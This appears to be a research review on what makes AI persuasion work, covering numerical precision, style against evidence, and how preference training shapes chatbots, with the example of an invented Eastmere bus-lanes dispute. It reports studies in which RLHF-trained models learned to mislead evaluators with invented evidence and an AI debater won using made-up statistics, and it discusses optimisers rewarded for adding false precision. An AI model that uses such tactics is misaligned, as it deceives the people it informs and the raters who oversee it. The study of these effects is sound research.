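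Krull and colleagues also tested whether precision affects behaviour. In two university buildings, they put up posters beside the lifts saying that seven minutes of climbing stairs helps to reduce the risk of a heart attack. One building's posters gave the reduction as 60%, the other's as 61.87%, and a third building had no posters. Over 36 days and 23,766 lift journeys, neither version made a detectable difference. In a second experiment, an observer counted people using the stairs and the lift in three other buildings, and again neither version had a detectable effect.

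These results provide little evidence about precision, because a message with no effect can't show whether its wording matters. Stair use also had little room to rise in the second experiment, where about 91% of the people counted were already using the stairs.

The three effects would matter to an AI persuader in different situations. If a chatbot tells an Eastmere resident that the bus lanes cost £412,300, anchoring might influence her guess about the cost of lanes in the next town. If it tells her that waiting times fell by 19.7%, it succeeds only if she believes that they fell, and anchoring experiments don't measure whether people believe a claim.

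### Two explanations for the effect

Janiszewski and Uy proposed that an exact figure makes people think in smaller units. Suppose someone who hears that a television sells for $5,000 adjusts her guess in steps of $100, while someone who hears $4,988 adjusts in steps of $25. If both take three steps, the first adjusts by $300 and the second by $75, a gap of $225. If they have reason to take six steps, the gap doubles to $450. This explanation doesn't depend on what people think of the source, so exact figures should affect people's guesses as much when they come from a chatbot as when they come from a person.

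The alternative is that people draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of detail, because they expect cooperative speakers to say only what is relevant and supported. In a pilot study by Zhang and Schwarz, 82% of 45 people thought a marathon winner's time was more likely to suggest a close race when reported as 2 hours, 48 minutes and 2.92 seconds than as 2 hours and 48 minutes. A speaker would have little other reason to mention fractions of a second. On this account, precision should matter only when people think the speaker chose it for a good reason.

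Some evidence supports the smaller-units explanation. Thorsteinson notes that in Janiszewski and Uy's research, 73% of people who saw a round price gave a round answer, compared with just under half of those who saw an exact price. In another of their experiments, people had extra information that made the round price more credible, but the exact price still had a stronger effect on their answers. If precision worked only by making a price credible, that information should have narrowed the gap. However, the experiment had only 45 participants.

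The replication counts against this explanation because it found no sign of an effect that Janiszewski and Uy had predicted. They expected the gap between round and exact prices to grow when people had more reason to adjust, as in the example with six steps. They found this in two experiments, but the second result was only just statistically significant, even though that experiment had 149 people and the first had 59.

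Researchers also disagree about whether people adjust in steps at all. The explanation requires people to adjust away from an anchor in one direction, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that they do. The overall results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, by contrast, fitted theories of adjustment relatively well.

Bargaining experiments give more support to the idea that exact figures work through what people conclude about the speaker, but their results differ on which conclusions matter. In earlier work that Thorsteinson reviews, the speaker's apparent competence helped explain the effect, and the use of smaller units did not. In Thorsteinson's first experiment, neither helped explain it. Across all three of his experiments, exact offers seemed to work partly by affecting how fair people thought the offer was.

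Both explanations could be partly right. Zhang and Schwarz suggest that people may form a detailed mental picture of a figure only if they think the detail is informative.

### When a computer gives the figure

Zhang and Schwarz asked 112 Americans to guess what retailers paid for a DVD drive on sale at either $29.75 or $30. Half the participants read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others chose three online shops from a list of five, saw a message that a program was fetching prices, and then saw the average it had supposedly calculated.

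| Source of the price | Average guess below $30 | Average guess below $29.75 | Effect of precision (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 lower | $4.70 lower | 0.82 |
| Computer program | $7.60 lower | $8.10 lower | 0.1, in the opposite direction |

The effect of precision differed significantly between the two sources, but each group had only about 28 people. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 1.4 for the retailer and about −0.6 to 0.4 for the computer program, so precision could still have a moderate effect in the usual direction for the program.

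The experiment varied how the price was produced as well as whether its source was human. A retailer knows what the item cost when it sets a price, so an exact price might contain a clue about that cost. The program averaged three prices, which can produce odd cents by arithmetic alone. People may have ignored the extra digits because they came from averaging, and might have responded differently if a program had recommended a price and explained why.

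The results count against another possible explanation, that people read a computer's $30 as exactly $30.00. *Imprecise personae* gives some reason to expect that reading, since it reports that listeners interpreted a speaker's figures more exactly when the speaker seemed "nerdy" than when the speaker seemed laid-back. But if people had treated both of the program's figures as exact, both should have had about as strong an effect as the retailer's $29.75, and instead their effect was about as weak as that of the retailer's $30.

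The effect of precision also depended on the question. In a second experiment, 95 people, most of them students, read that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had made either 50.2% or 50% of his shots. Their guesses for the player ranked eighth averaged 47.3% after the exact figure and 41.0% after the round one. For the player ranked 108th, precision made no significant difference to their guesses. A fraction of a percentage point seems relevant only when comparing players with similar rankings.

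It is unclear whether the result for the computer program applies to chatbots. A chatbot answers questions and seems to choose what to mention, so users may assume it had a reason for giving a decimal. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also trusted language models more often than human advisers. But a user who thinks a chatbot just copies figures from a database might treat its decimals like those of the price program.

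Recent research on AI advice makes it plausible that exact figures add credibility, but does not test this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which explanations and expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI. Citations could increase trust even when the sources only weakly supported the claim. An exact figure might also increase trust, by giving readers the impression that someone has checked it.

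A direct test would show people the same reply about the Eastmere bus lanes with either "20%" or "19.7%" and attribute it to a council officer, a chatbot or an automatic counter. It should measure whether people believe waits fell and, separately, whether they support the lanes. It would need about 390 people for each version from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 within a single source.

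### Experts, suspicion and memory

Too much precision can backfire with experts. In experiments that Thorsteinson cites, amateurs were willing to pay more for a house as its asking price became more exact, from €980,000 up to figures such as €981,218.37. Estate agents were willing to pay more when the price was moderately exact than when it was round, but not when it was very exact. They seemed to take the extra digits as a sign that the seller was incompetent. Car salespeople reacted similarly, but not when the seller explained how he had arrived at the figure. A language model can easily add such an explanation, whether or not it describes a real calculation.

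Schultze looked for the same backfiring effect in advice and did not find it. This may be because people see exact digits as a sign of care in an estimate, even though they find them amateurish in a house price.

Distrust also seems to weaken the effect in some settings. In earlier experiments by Zhang and Schwarz, precision stopped mattering when the speaker seemed untrustworthy, self-interested or incompetent in the subject. Exact figures should therefore help a chatbot less when people know it is campaigning. But Mason and colleagues acknowledge that people who bargain also expect the other side to mislead them, and exact offers still worked. This may be because people can think an opponent is biased and still believe she has done her research.

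Thorsteinson tested whether people resist an exact offer when they know it may be a tactic. In the first experiment, 292 people imagined receiving a salary offer of $40,000 or $39,982. Some of those offered $39,982 also read that companies sometimes use exact offers to keep counteroffers low, and that this company might be doing so.

| Offer | Average counteroffer | Share who would negotiate |
|---|---|---|
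| Round | $46,416 | 29% |
| Exact | $43,800 | 40% |
| Exact, with a warning | $43,372 | 57% |

The warning did not weaken the exact figure's effect on counteroffers, but it made people more likely to negotiate. If everyone who chose to negotiate asked for their group's average counteroffer and everyone else asked for nothing more, the average rise requested would be about $1,840 after the round offer, $1,540 after the exact one and $1,920 after the exact one with a warning. Knowing about a tactic can therefore protect people even if it still influences them, provided that knowledge prompts them to question the offer.

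Exact figures are also harder to remember. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) had 1,300 people read extracts from news stories. Half saw exact numbers, such as 3,792 square feet, and half saw rounded ones, such as 4,000. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the exact number, whichever version the person had read. People who saw rounded numbers were still more likely to recall a number correctly, by more than 20 percentage points.

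A persuader who wants people to repeat a claim to their neighbours might do better with a memorable figure such as "about a fifth" than with an exact one, although remembering a figure is different from believing it. Round numbers are also easier to process. If exactness and ease of processing both make a claim more credible, a writer has to trade one against the other when stating a number, and an optimiser would have to determine which matters more for each audience.

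### Whether precision is a sign of knowledge

Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, illustrate the problem by comparing two guesses at the height of Mount Everest, 9 km and 8,925 metres. The exact guess is closer to the true height, which they give as 8,844 metres. But it implies accuracy to the nearest metre and is wrong by about 80 metres, whereas the round guess is correct to the nearest kilometre.

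Welsh and colleagues tested whether more precise answers tend to be more accurate. They had 40 people read 40 facts and then answer questions about 20 of them. Every correct answer was a four-digit number that did not end in zero, but people rounded about half of their answers. Their more precise answers tended to be closer to the truth. The average correlation between precision and accuracy was 0.22, compared with 0.27 between stated confidence and accuracy.

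Precision also gave some information about accuracy that stated confidence did not. Among people who sometimes rounded, its average correlation with accuracy was still 0.18 after controlling for confidence. These correlations are weak, but Welsh and colleagues expected their choice of questions to weaken them. In two smaller pilot studies, with 36 and 15 people, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.34. Listeners therefore have some reason to put trust in an exact figure from an ordinary speaker, but only a little.

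Seven of the 40 people never rounded. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these seven filled in the last digits more or less at random when they didn't know them. Seven people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their answers show how precision can be a misleading cue to accuracy. It would mislead in the same way if a language model gave decimals whether or not it had data.

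Even an honest speaker can have reason to add false precision. Nguyen and colleagues recount that an expedition measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002, so that nobody would think the figure was rounded. If people find exact figures more convincing, an optimiser would be rewarded for the same kind of change, such as turning a correct 20% into an incorrect 19.7%.

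## How style compares with arguments and evidence

How much an optimiser would gain by turning 20% into 19.7% depends on what else it could change. Across many experiments on ordinary persuasive messages, adding evidence or using stronger arguments made more difference on average than changing the style, and adding evidence was also more reliable. But these experiments are more informative about the amount of evidence than about its quality, and the number of arguments alone can sway people who care little about an issue. A few experiments have kept an AI's conclusion the same and changed how it was presented. They suggest that giving reasons makes people rely on the AI more, but they don't show that more persuasive wording adds anything.

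### Thirty choices on one scale

The broadest comparison is O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. It covers 30 choices a writer might make, such as whether to use humour or tell a story. The median effect of these choices was about r = 0.10 (d = 0.20).

| Choice | Mean r | As d | 95% prediction interval for r | Rough chance of backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 0.018 | 0.04 | −0.195 to 0.230 | 43% |
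| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 0.059 | 0.12 | −0.103 to 0.218 | 23% |
| Faster speech | 0.067 | 0.13 | −0.387 to 0.495 | 39% |
| Vivid instead of pallid presentation | 0.150 | 0.30 | −0.168 to 0.440 | 17% |
| Stronger arguments | 0.190 | 0.39 | −0.084 to 0.437 | 8% |
| More evidence | 0.225 | 0.46 | 0.040 to 0.395 | 1% |

The last column gives estimates of how often each choice would make a message less persuasive in a new setting. They are calculated from the prediction intervals and assume the true effects roughly follow a bell curve.

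The four changes of style have an average r of 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the two changes of substance. But the confidence interval for vividness (0.090 to 0.210) overlaps heavily with the one for argument strength (0.109 to 0.268), so these data don't establish that making an argument stronger persuades people more than making it more vivid.

For 28 of the 30 choices, the prediction interval includes zero, so even a choice that helps on average could backfire next time. The two exceptions are presenting more evidence and a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something odd, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds a reason to buy. Disrupt-then-reframe had the largest average effect (r = 0.287), with a prediction interval from 0.225 to 0.347. So a trick of presentation can work reliably, although the evidence for this one comes from 14 studies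 with 1,106 people, and the technique is meant to get quick agreement to a request, not to change an opinion.

Unreliable effects are a bigger problem for someone giving general advice than for a persuasion optimiser, which can test each message and drop the failures. In about one in six new settings, faster speech should have an r above 0.29, and more evidence an r above 0.31. An optimiser that could identify those settings would therefore gain almost as much from faster speech as from more evidence. But identifying them takes a lot of data. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculate that a study needs 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.10, and the median study in their review had 161.

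O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on whether the small advantages of different writing choices add up when combined. Matching the choices to the audience or topic helped only a little. For the 15 choices with enough data, they looked for the single condition under which each worked best, such as a particular kind of audience, and the median gain in r was 0.06. They acknowledge that researchers may not yet have tested the conditions that matter most.

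None of the 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review exactly matches ease of processing, confidence or numerical precision. Intense language partly resembles a confident tone, and vividness partly resembles concrete wording. The nearest match to precision was a meta-analysis on quantification, which they left out because it had fewer than ten effects. The corrected effect of repetition (0.37) is not far below that of more evidence (0.46), but the two aren't directly comparable, because the repetition figure is for how true people rate a single statement, whereas the review covers attitudes, intentions and behaviour as well as beliefs.

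### What makes an argument strong

The figure for stronger arguments depends on how researchers decide which arguments are strong. Petty and Cacioppo asked test readers to think about each argument, and counted a message as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), O'Keefe objected that this makes the main prediction true by definition. If strong arguments are defined as the ones people find convincing when they think about them, they will necessarily convince people who think about them.

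The 2002 paper tested whether the strong arguments were also better by a standard that did not depend on readers' reactions. Two judges examined 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for making students pass a final exam before graduating. For each argument, they answered critical questions, such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. About 25% of the answers about the weak arguments were unfavourable, compared with 3% for the strong ones.

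The strong arguments, however, gave better reasons to expect the exam to have the promised effects, and those effects were more desirable. For example, one strong argument promised higher starting salaries, while a weak one promised more support from parents. Areni and Lutz (1988) found in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* that the usual materials do not separate these two qualities. Their participants noticed the difference in desirability but not in how likely the effects were.

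*A Normative And Empirical Approach* therefore kept the promised benefits the same and weakened only the support for them. Sixty Dutch students read about a proposed oral exam. In the strong version, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam. The weak version added that the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over that period, which could explain the rise. It supported the claim that the exam improved teachers with only a teacher's word, and the claim about salaries with a single example from a catering school.

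The weakened arguments persuaded the students about as well as the strong ones, even when the exam was going to affect them. The experiment had only 15 students per version, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that O'Keefe and Hoeken report. But the students also listed 302 positive or negative thoughts about the message, and only two of those mentioned the weaknesses.

In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied the desirability and likelihood of effects separately, and found that arguments promising more desirable effects were more persuasive. An AI might therefore become more persuasive by promising more, without better support. If it told an Eastmere resident that the bus lanes would shorten her journey, clean the air and raise the value of her house, she might respond to how much she wanted those things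 without asking whether bus lanes cause them. In a study that relied on test readers, this could count as a stronger argument.

### When the number of arguments is itself a cue

The amount of evidence may also sway readers, whatever its quality. Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984 by varying the number and quality of arguments. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) describes one of the experiments. Students read about a proposal to raise tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one. The message gave three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six.

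Responses to the six-argument message show whether students judged the arguments or just counted them, because it added three poor arguments to the three strong ones. Students whose own fees might rise judged the arguments on their merits, while those reading about the distant university seemed to count them and conclude that more was better. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites a similar result from Petty and Cacioppo's work, in which people who seemed to be relying on rules of thumb agreed more with a message that had nine arguments than with one that had three.

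Other experiments have not found the same pattern. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave people two or six arguments from a likeable or unlikeable speaker. Six arguments changed opinions more than two did only among people who expected to discuss the topic later. Those who expected to discuss a different topic may have found it easier to judge by the speaker's likeability than by the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments with three, and made some students highly involved by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect.

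Uninvolved readers are therefore sometimes swayed by the number of arguments, but this doesn't work on everyone. For people who read closely, adding weak arguments can even make strong ones less persuasive, although the evidence on this is mixed. An optimiser that sent every reader long lists of points would gain support from people who were skimming and might lose some from people with a stake in the issue.

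Repetition seems to follow a similar pattern. When people give a message little thought, repeating it can make both weak and strong arguments more persuasive. When they think more carefully, repetition no longer helps the weak arguments. This is some of the more direct evidence that familiarity affects whether people agree with an argument, as well as how true they rate trivia.

These results affect how to interpret the average of 0.225 for more evidence. O'Keefe and Hoeken took those data from a dissertation by the communication researcher James Stiff, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, which pooled studies of how supporting information affects attitudes. Because the comparison is between more and less evidence, some of the effect may come from readers who weighed the evidence and some from readers who only noticed how much there was. The average can't separate the two, so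 it supports the evidence view's prediction about what an optimiser would add to its messages, but not the idea that people respond to the evidence because it is good.

### The same conclusion from an AI, presented differently

Experiments can keep an AI's conclusion the same and vary only the text around it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers with and without an explanation. When the model cited no sources, people who saw an explanation answered 78.2% of questions correctly if the model was right, but only 17.2% if it was wrong. People who saw only the answer did worse when the model was right and better when it was wrong. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which made wrong answers harder to catch.

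That experiment doesn't separate the reasons from the way the model worded them. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, published in May 2026, comes closer. Laura Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people to judge either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about each person, such as school absences or education, along with a prediction from GPT-4o. The prediction came with one of the following:

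- no explanation
- a neutral explanation
- a somewhat persuasive explanation
- an extremely persuasive explanation

The researchers used only cases in which the model made the same prediction for every style of explanation they requested. The explanations were also similar in length and reading level. The similar length matters because, as Marusich and colleagues note, asking a model for a different persuasive style usually changes how much it writes.

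Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people did not follow the AI more often as its explanations became more persuasive. They followed it significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The increase for the somewhat persuasive explanation fell just short of significance, and reliance seemed to drop back with the extremely persuasive one. The explanations did not detectably change the accuracy of people's decisions.

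An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy stayed the same because much of the extra reliance came on cases where the AI was wrong. The model worked from the same kind of facts that participants could see in the table, so its explanation interpreted those facts but added little new evidence. The presence of an explanation may therefore have worked partly as a surface cue, much as longer explanations did in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

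The experiment has several limits as a test of style:

- Only 80 people saw each kind of presentation. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.44, so a smaller benefit from persuasive wording could easily have gone unnoticed.
- The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. A quietly confident tone might do better.
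- Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to discount wording that misled them.

It also measured reliance on predictions about strangers, not change of opinion.

### AI persuaders compared with human ones

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans (g = 0.02, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), though results varied considerably between studies. Language models write more smoothly than ordinary people, so they should have been much more persuasive if fluent prose gave a large advantage in changing minds.

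The near-zero average difference in persuasiveness between models and people is some indirect evidence against a large effect of fluency. It is indirect because changing the writer also changes the content, length and tone. In the studies that Hölbling and colleagues reviewed, human messages were typically more vivid and personal, while models relied more on analysis and information. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar difference in essays. People more often argued from personal experience, while text written with a model's help used more statistics, logical arguments and expert opinion. A model could therefore gain persuasiveness by being fluent and lose as much by being impersonal, which would leave the average difference close to zero.

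The models were also old. About 40% of the participants read text from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which wrote much less well than current models. Nearly half of the participants came from a single paper on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The outcomes ranged from support for a policy to how effective people thought a message was. The latter is a poor measure of whether the message changed their minds.

People's beliefs about the source can also hide an advantage from style. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which people generally rated the same arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human. If participants knew or guessed that a model was writing, distrust of AI might have offset a benefit from its style.

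Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain why results varied between studies. When they analysed the type of model, the topic and the format together, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. This would fit the evidence view, because a model can answer objections in a conversation. But the analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, so the pattern could be due to chance in a few studies.

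Ease of processing does not obviously explain why models sometimes persuade better than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models outperformed humans who had a financial incentive to persuade. The models' messages were much longer and had more complex sentences, which should make them harder to process. That complexity did not fully account for the models' advantage. The advantage shrank as the experiment went on, and people who had resisted a model's deceptive advice were less likely to follow such advice afterwards. The same did not happen with human persuaders. This fits the valid-cue view, although people might have been learning to distrust the models themselves rather than any feature of their style.

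The survey describes one larger advantage for AI. An ordinary AI debater did about as well as humans, but a version that used personalised messages and made-up statistics beat human-written arguments by nearly 20 percentage points. Because the researchers added both at once, the result doesn't show how much the false statistics contributed. But both changed what the debater argued, and the ordinary version was already fluent without doing better than people.

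## What training on human approval selects for

Developers already optimise chatbots against human judgment when they train them to give replies that people prefer. The results are the best practical evidence for the view that an optimiser would easily find these features. Raters miss more factual errors when a reply sounds assertive, and the reward models that developers train on such ratings give lower scores to hedged replies, even when the answer is the same. But the evidence on whether raters prefer longer replies is mixed, and there is little evidence that they prefer simple wording or exact figures. These studies also measure approval, not change of opinion.

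### How preference training works

The usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to give the chosen replies higher scores than the rejected ones.
3. The chatbot writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely.

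The gap between two scores stands for a probability:

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 0.5 more than B, the reward model is predicting that raters will choose A about 62% of the time.

The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers use a setting, β, to limit how far training moves the chatbot from its original behaviour, and a lower β allows more change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result that training, if run to its optimum, multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Suppose a chatbot hedges half of its answers about the Eastmere bus lanes, plain answers score 0.5 higher than hedged ones, and β is 0.2. The odds of a plain answer would rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, so 92% of its answers would be plain, even though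 raters preferred plain answers only 62% of the time. Real training may stop before this point, but it would still shift the chatbot towards plain answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that a reply's actual correctness, a hurried rater's judgement of it and the reward model's prediction can differ in this process. A rater can see at once that one reply says waits "fell by a fifth" and another says they "may have fallen by about a fifth", but she would have to find the council's timings to know which is better supported.

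### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They told language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

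| Instruction to the model | Replies with factual errors, careful check | Replies with factual errors, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| No instruction about tone | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 24.6% | 2.2% |

Crowd workers reported about a third as many errors in authoritative replies as in cautious ones, although the careful check found about twice as many in the authoritative replies. The careful check is the weaker part of this evidence, because it covered only about 50 or 60 replies of each kind and the people doing it knew what the experiment was about. But even if the true error rate was the same for every tone, the crowd workers should not have reported fewer errors in the authoritative replies.

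The instructions changed more than tone, however. The cautious replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The models also refused 24% of requests when told to be cautious, compared with 3.5% without the instruction. The table leaves out the refusals.

A separate group of raters scored the overall quality of replies. A factual error lowered that score much less than a refusal did. Quality and assertiveness were strongly correlated (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness made replies seem better or quality made them seem more assertive.

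Replies with more complex language also tended to get slightly higher quality scores. If raters favoured text that is easy to process, simpler replies should have scored higher. Perhaps raters take long words as a sign of expertise, in which case they might favour text that is harder to process.

### How reward models score hedging

Reward models can learn these habits from raters and exaggerate them. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four datasets of preferred and rejected texts and found hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters penalised hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty.

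A reward model trained on such data had much stronger preferences than the raters did. When it scored the openings of answers about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the formula above, the gap between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. In the datasets, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the reward model scored only the openings, which gave it little to judge besides the hedge.

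Marking down hedges can also be reasonable. When the same researchers asked nine chatbots to show how certain they were, 53% of the confident answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who couldn't check the facts would have done better to choose the confident answer, as the valid-cue view would predict.

Later experiments therefore kept the answer the same and changed only the stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to the end of each reply, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the reply was good or bad.

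Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including some of the highest-ranked, on answers phrased as "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

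It is less clear that the bias makes trained chatbots more overconfident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models used more hedges than expressions of certainty before preference training and fewer afterwards. Leng and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence clustered at the top of the scale after training. But their main results are mixed. For one model, Llama3-8B, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in 9 of 12 comparisons after ordinary preference training.

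Much of that improvement may come from better answers. On one set of maths problems, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the gap fell from 44 points to 26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99% before training, which left almost no room for a rise, and nearly 100% after. In a more recent experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, ordinary preference training did not change the model's stated confidence. Its developer had already trained that model to follow instructions, so most of any rise in confidence may have happened then.

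### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer replies until repetition became a problem. Reward models have often scored longer replies higher too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks among the features that can affect a reward model's score.

Developers noticed the length bias and trained newer reward models to avoid it, but some overcorrected. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model pad them to 477. An older reward model ranked the correct solution above a wrong one much more often when the correct solution was padded. Several newer models did so less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Padding makes a solution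 worse, so some penalty is fair, but it shouldn't outweigh correctness.

The change of direction suggests that approval doesn't always select the same surface cues. The cues an optimiser finds depend on which biases its developers have already looked for. None of these experiments varied how precisely a figure was stated, so they don't show whether approval favours "19.7%" over "about a fifth".

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

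Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes people worse at spotting errors. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to pick the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage, using a model's answer and argument as help. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The table gives the share of wrong answers that participants accepted as correct.

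| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models gave correct answers about as often as before, but they had become better at defending wrong ones. The trained reading model invented more plausible evidence, kept its argument consistent and made subtler errors of reasoning. One evaluator accepted an argument containing invented statistics and wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Sounding more confident was not the main method, and the programs became harder to read, which is the opposite of fluency. So the optimiser found ways to mislead people, but they look more like false evidence than the surface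 cues in the easy-route view.

However, the training had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could not check whether answers were correct. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

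Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences as the reward. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two settings.

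The correction makes the original numbers a poor guide to ordinary chatbots, which can often get approval by being right. Those numbers may be a better guide to a chatbot that a campaign has told to argue that the Eastmere lanes failed, because it can't get more reward by concluding that the lanes worked.

### What happens when developers correct a bias

Developers can correct the reward model, the data or the final ranking. Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to good and bad replies at random, then trained the reward model to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model had a calibration error 6.44 percentage points lower on the maths problems, with no loss of accuracy.

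Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity instead of its training. They found the pattern that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones and subtracted it before the model produced a score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models without lowering their average accuracy on a general test.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead changed how much each pair of replies counted in training. The reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favoured the wrong answer, and its overall accuracy held steady. A reward model can therefore learn more than surface cues from preference data.

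Human votes can also be used to test whether a reward model relies on length and formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses pairs of replies in which the voter rejected the one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, so a model that relied on those features would rank the pairs wrongly. Some public chatbot rankings also correct for such features. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, for instance, adjusts a chatbot's win rate for the length of its replies.

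Correcting one bias can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot with a penalty for each token it wrote. They ran the training four times at each of three settings.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the chatbot's answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and less accurate. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. One likely reason is that hedges add words, so the penalty also discouraged hedging.

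A standard test of the reward model would have missed this problem because it scores a fixed set of replies, and the problem appears only in the new replies that the chatbot learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published papers on correcting biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it elsewhere. This supports the part of the easy-route view that says an optimiser that can no longer use one easy cue may soon find another.

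### Approval compared with change of opinion

Raters in these experiments mostly judged whether a reply was good or correct. Hosking and colleagues asked their raters to imagine they had sent the request and say how happy they would be with the reply. Someone who wants a recipe has good reason to dislike "I'm not sure", but that dislike doesn't show that a hedge would weaken an argument about immigration. Gaertig and Simmons found that giving a range made people slightly more likely to follow a forecast.

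Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion, because their evaluators had to decide which answer to believe. But the questions were about passages the evaluators had just been given, so the evaluators had no existing opinion to defend.

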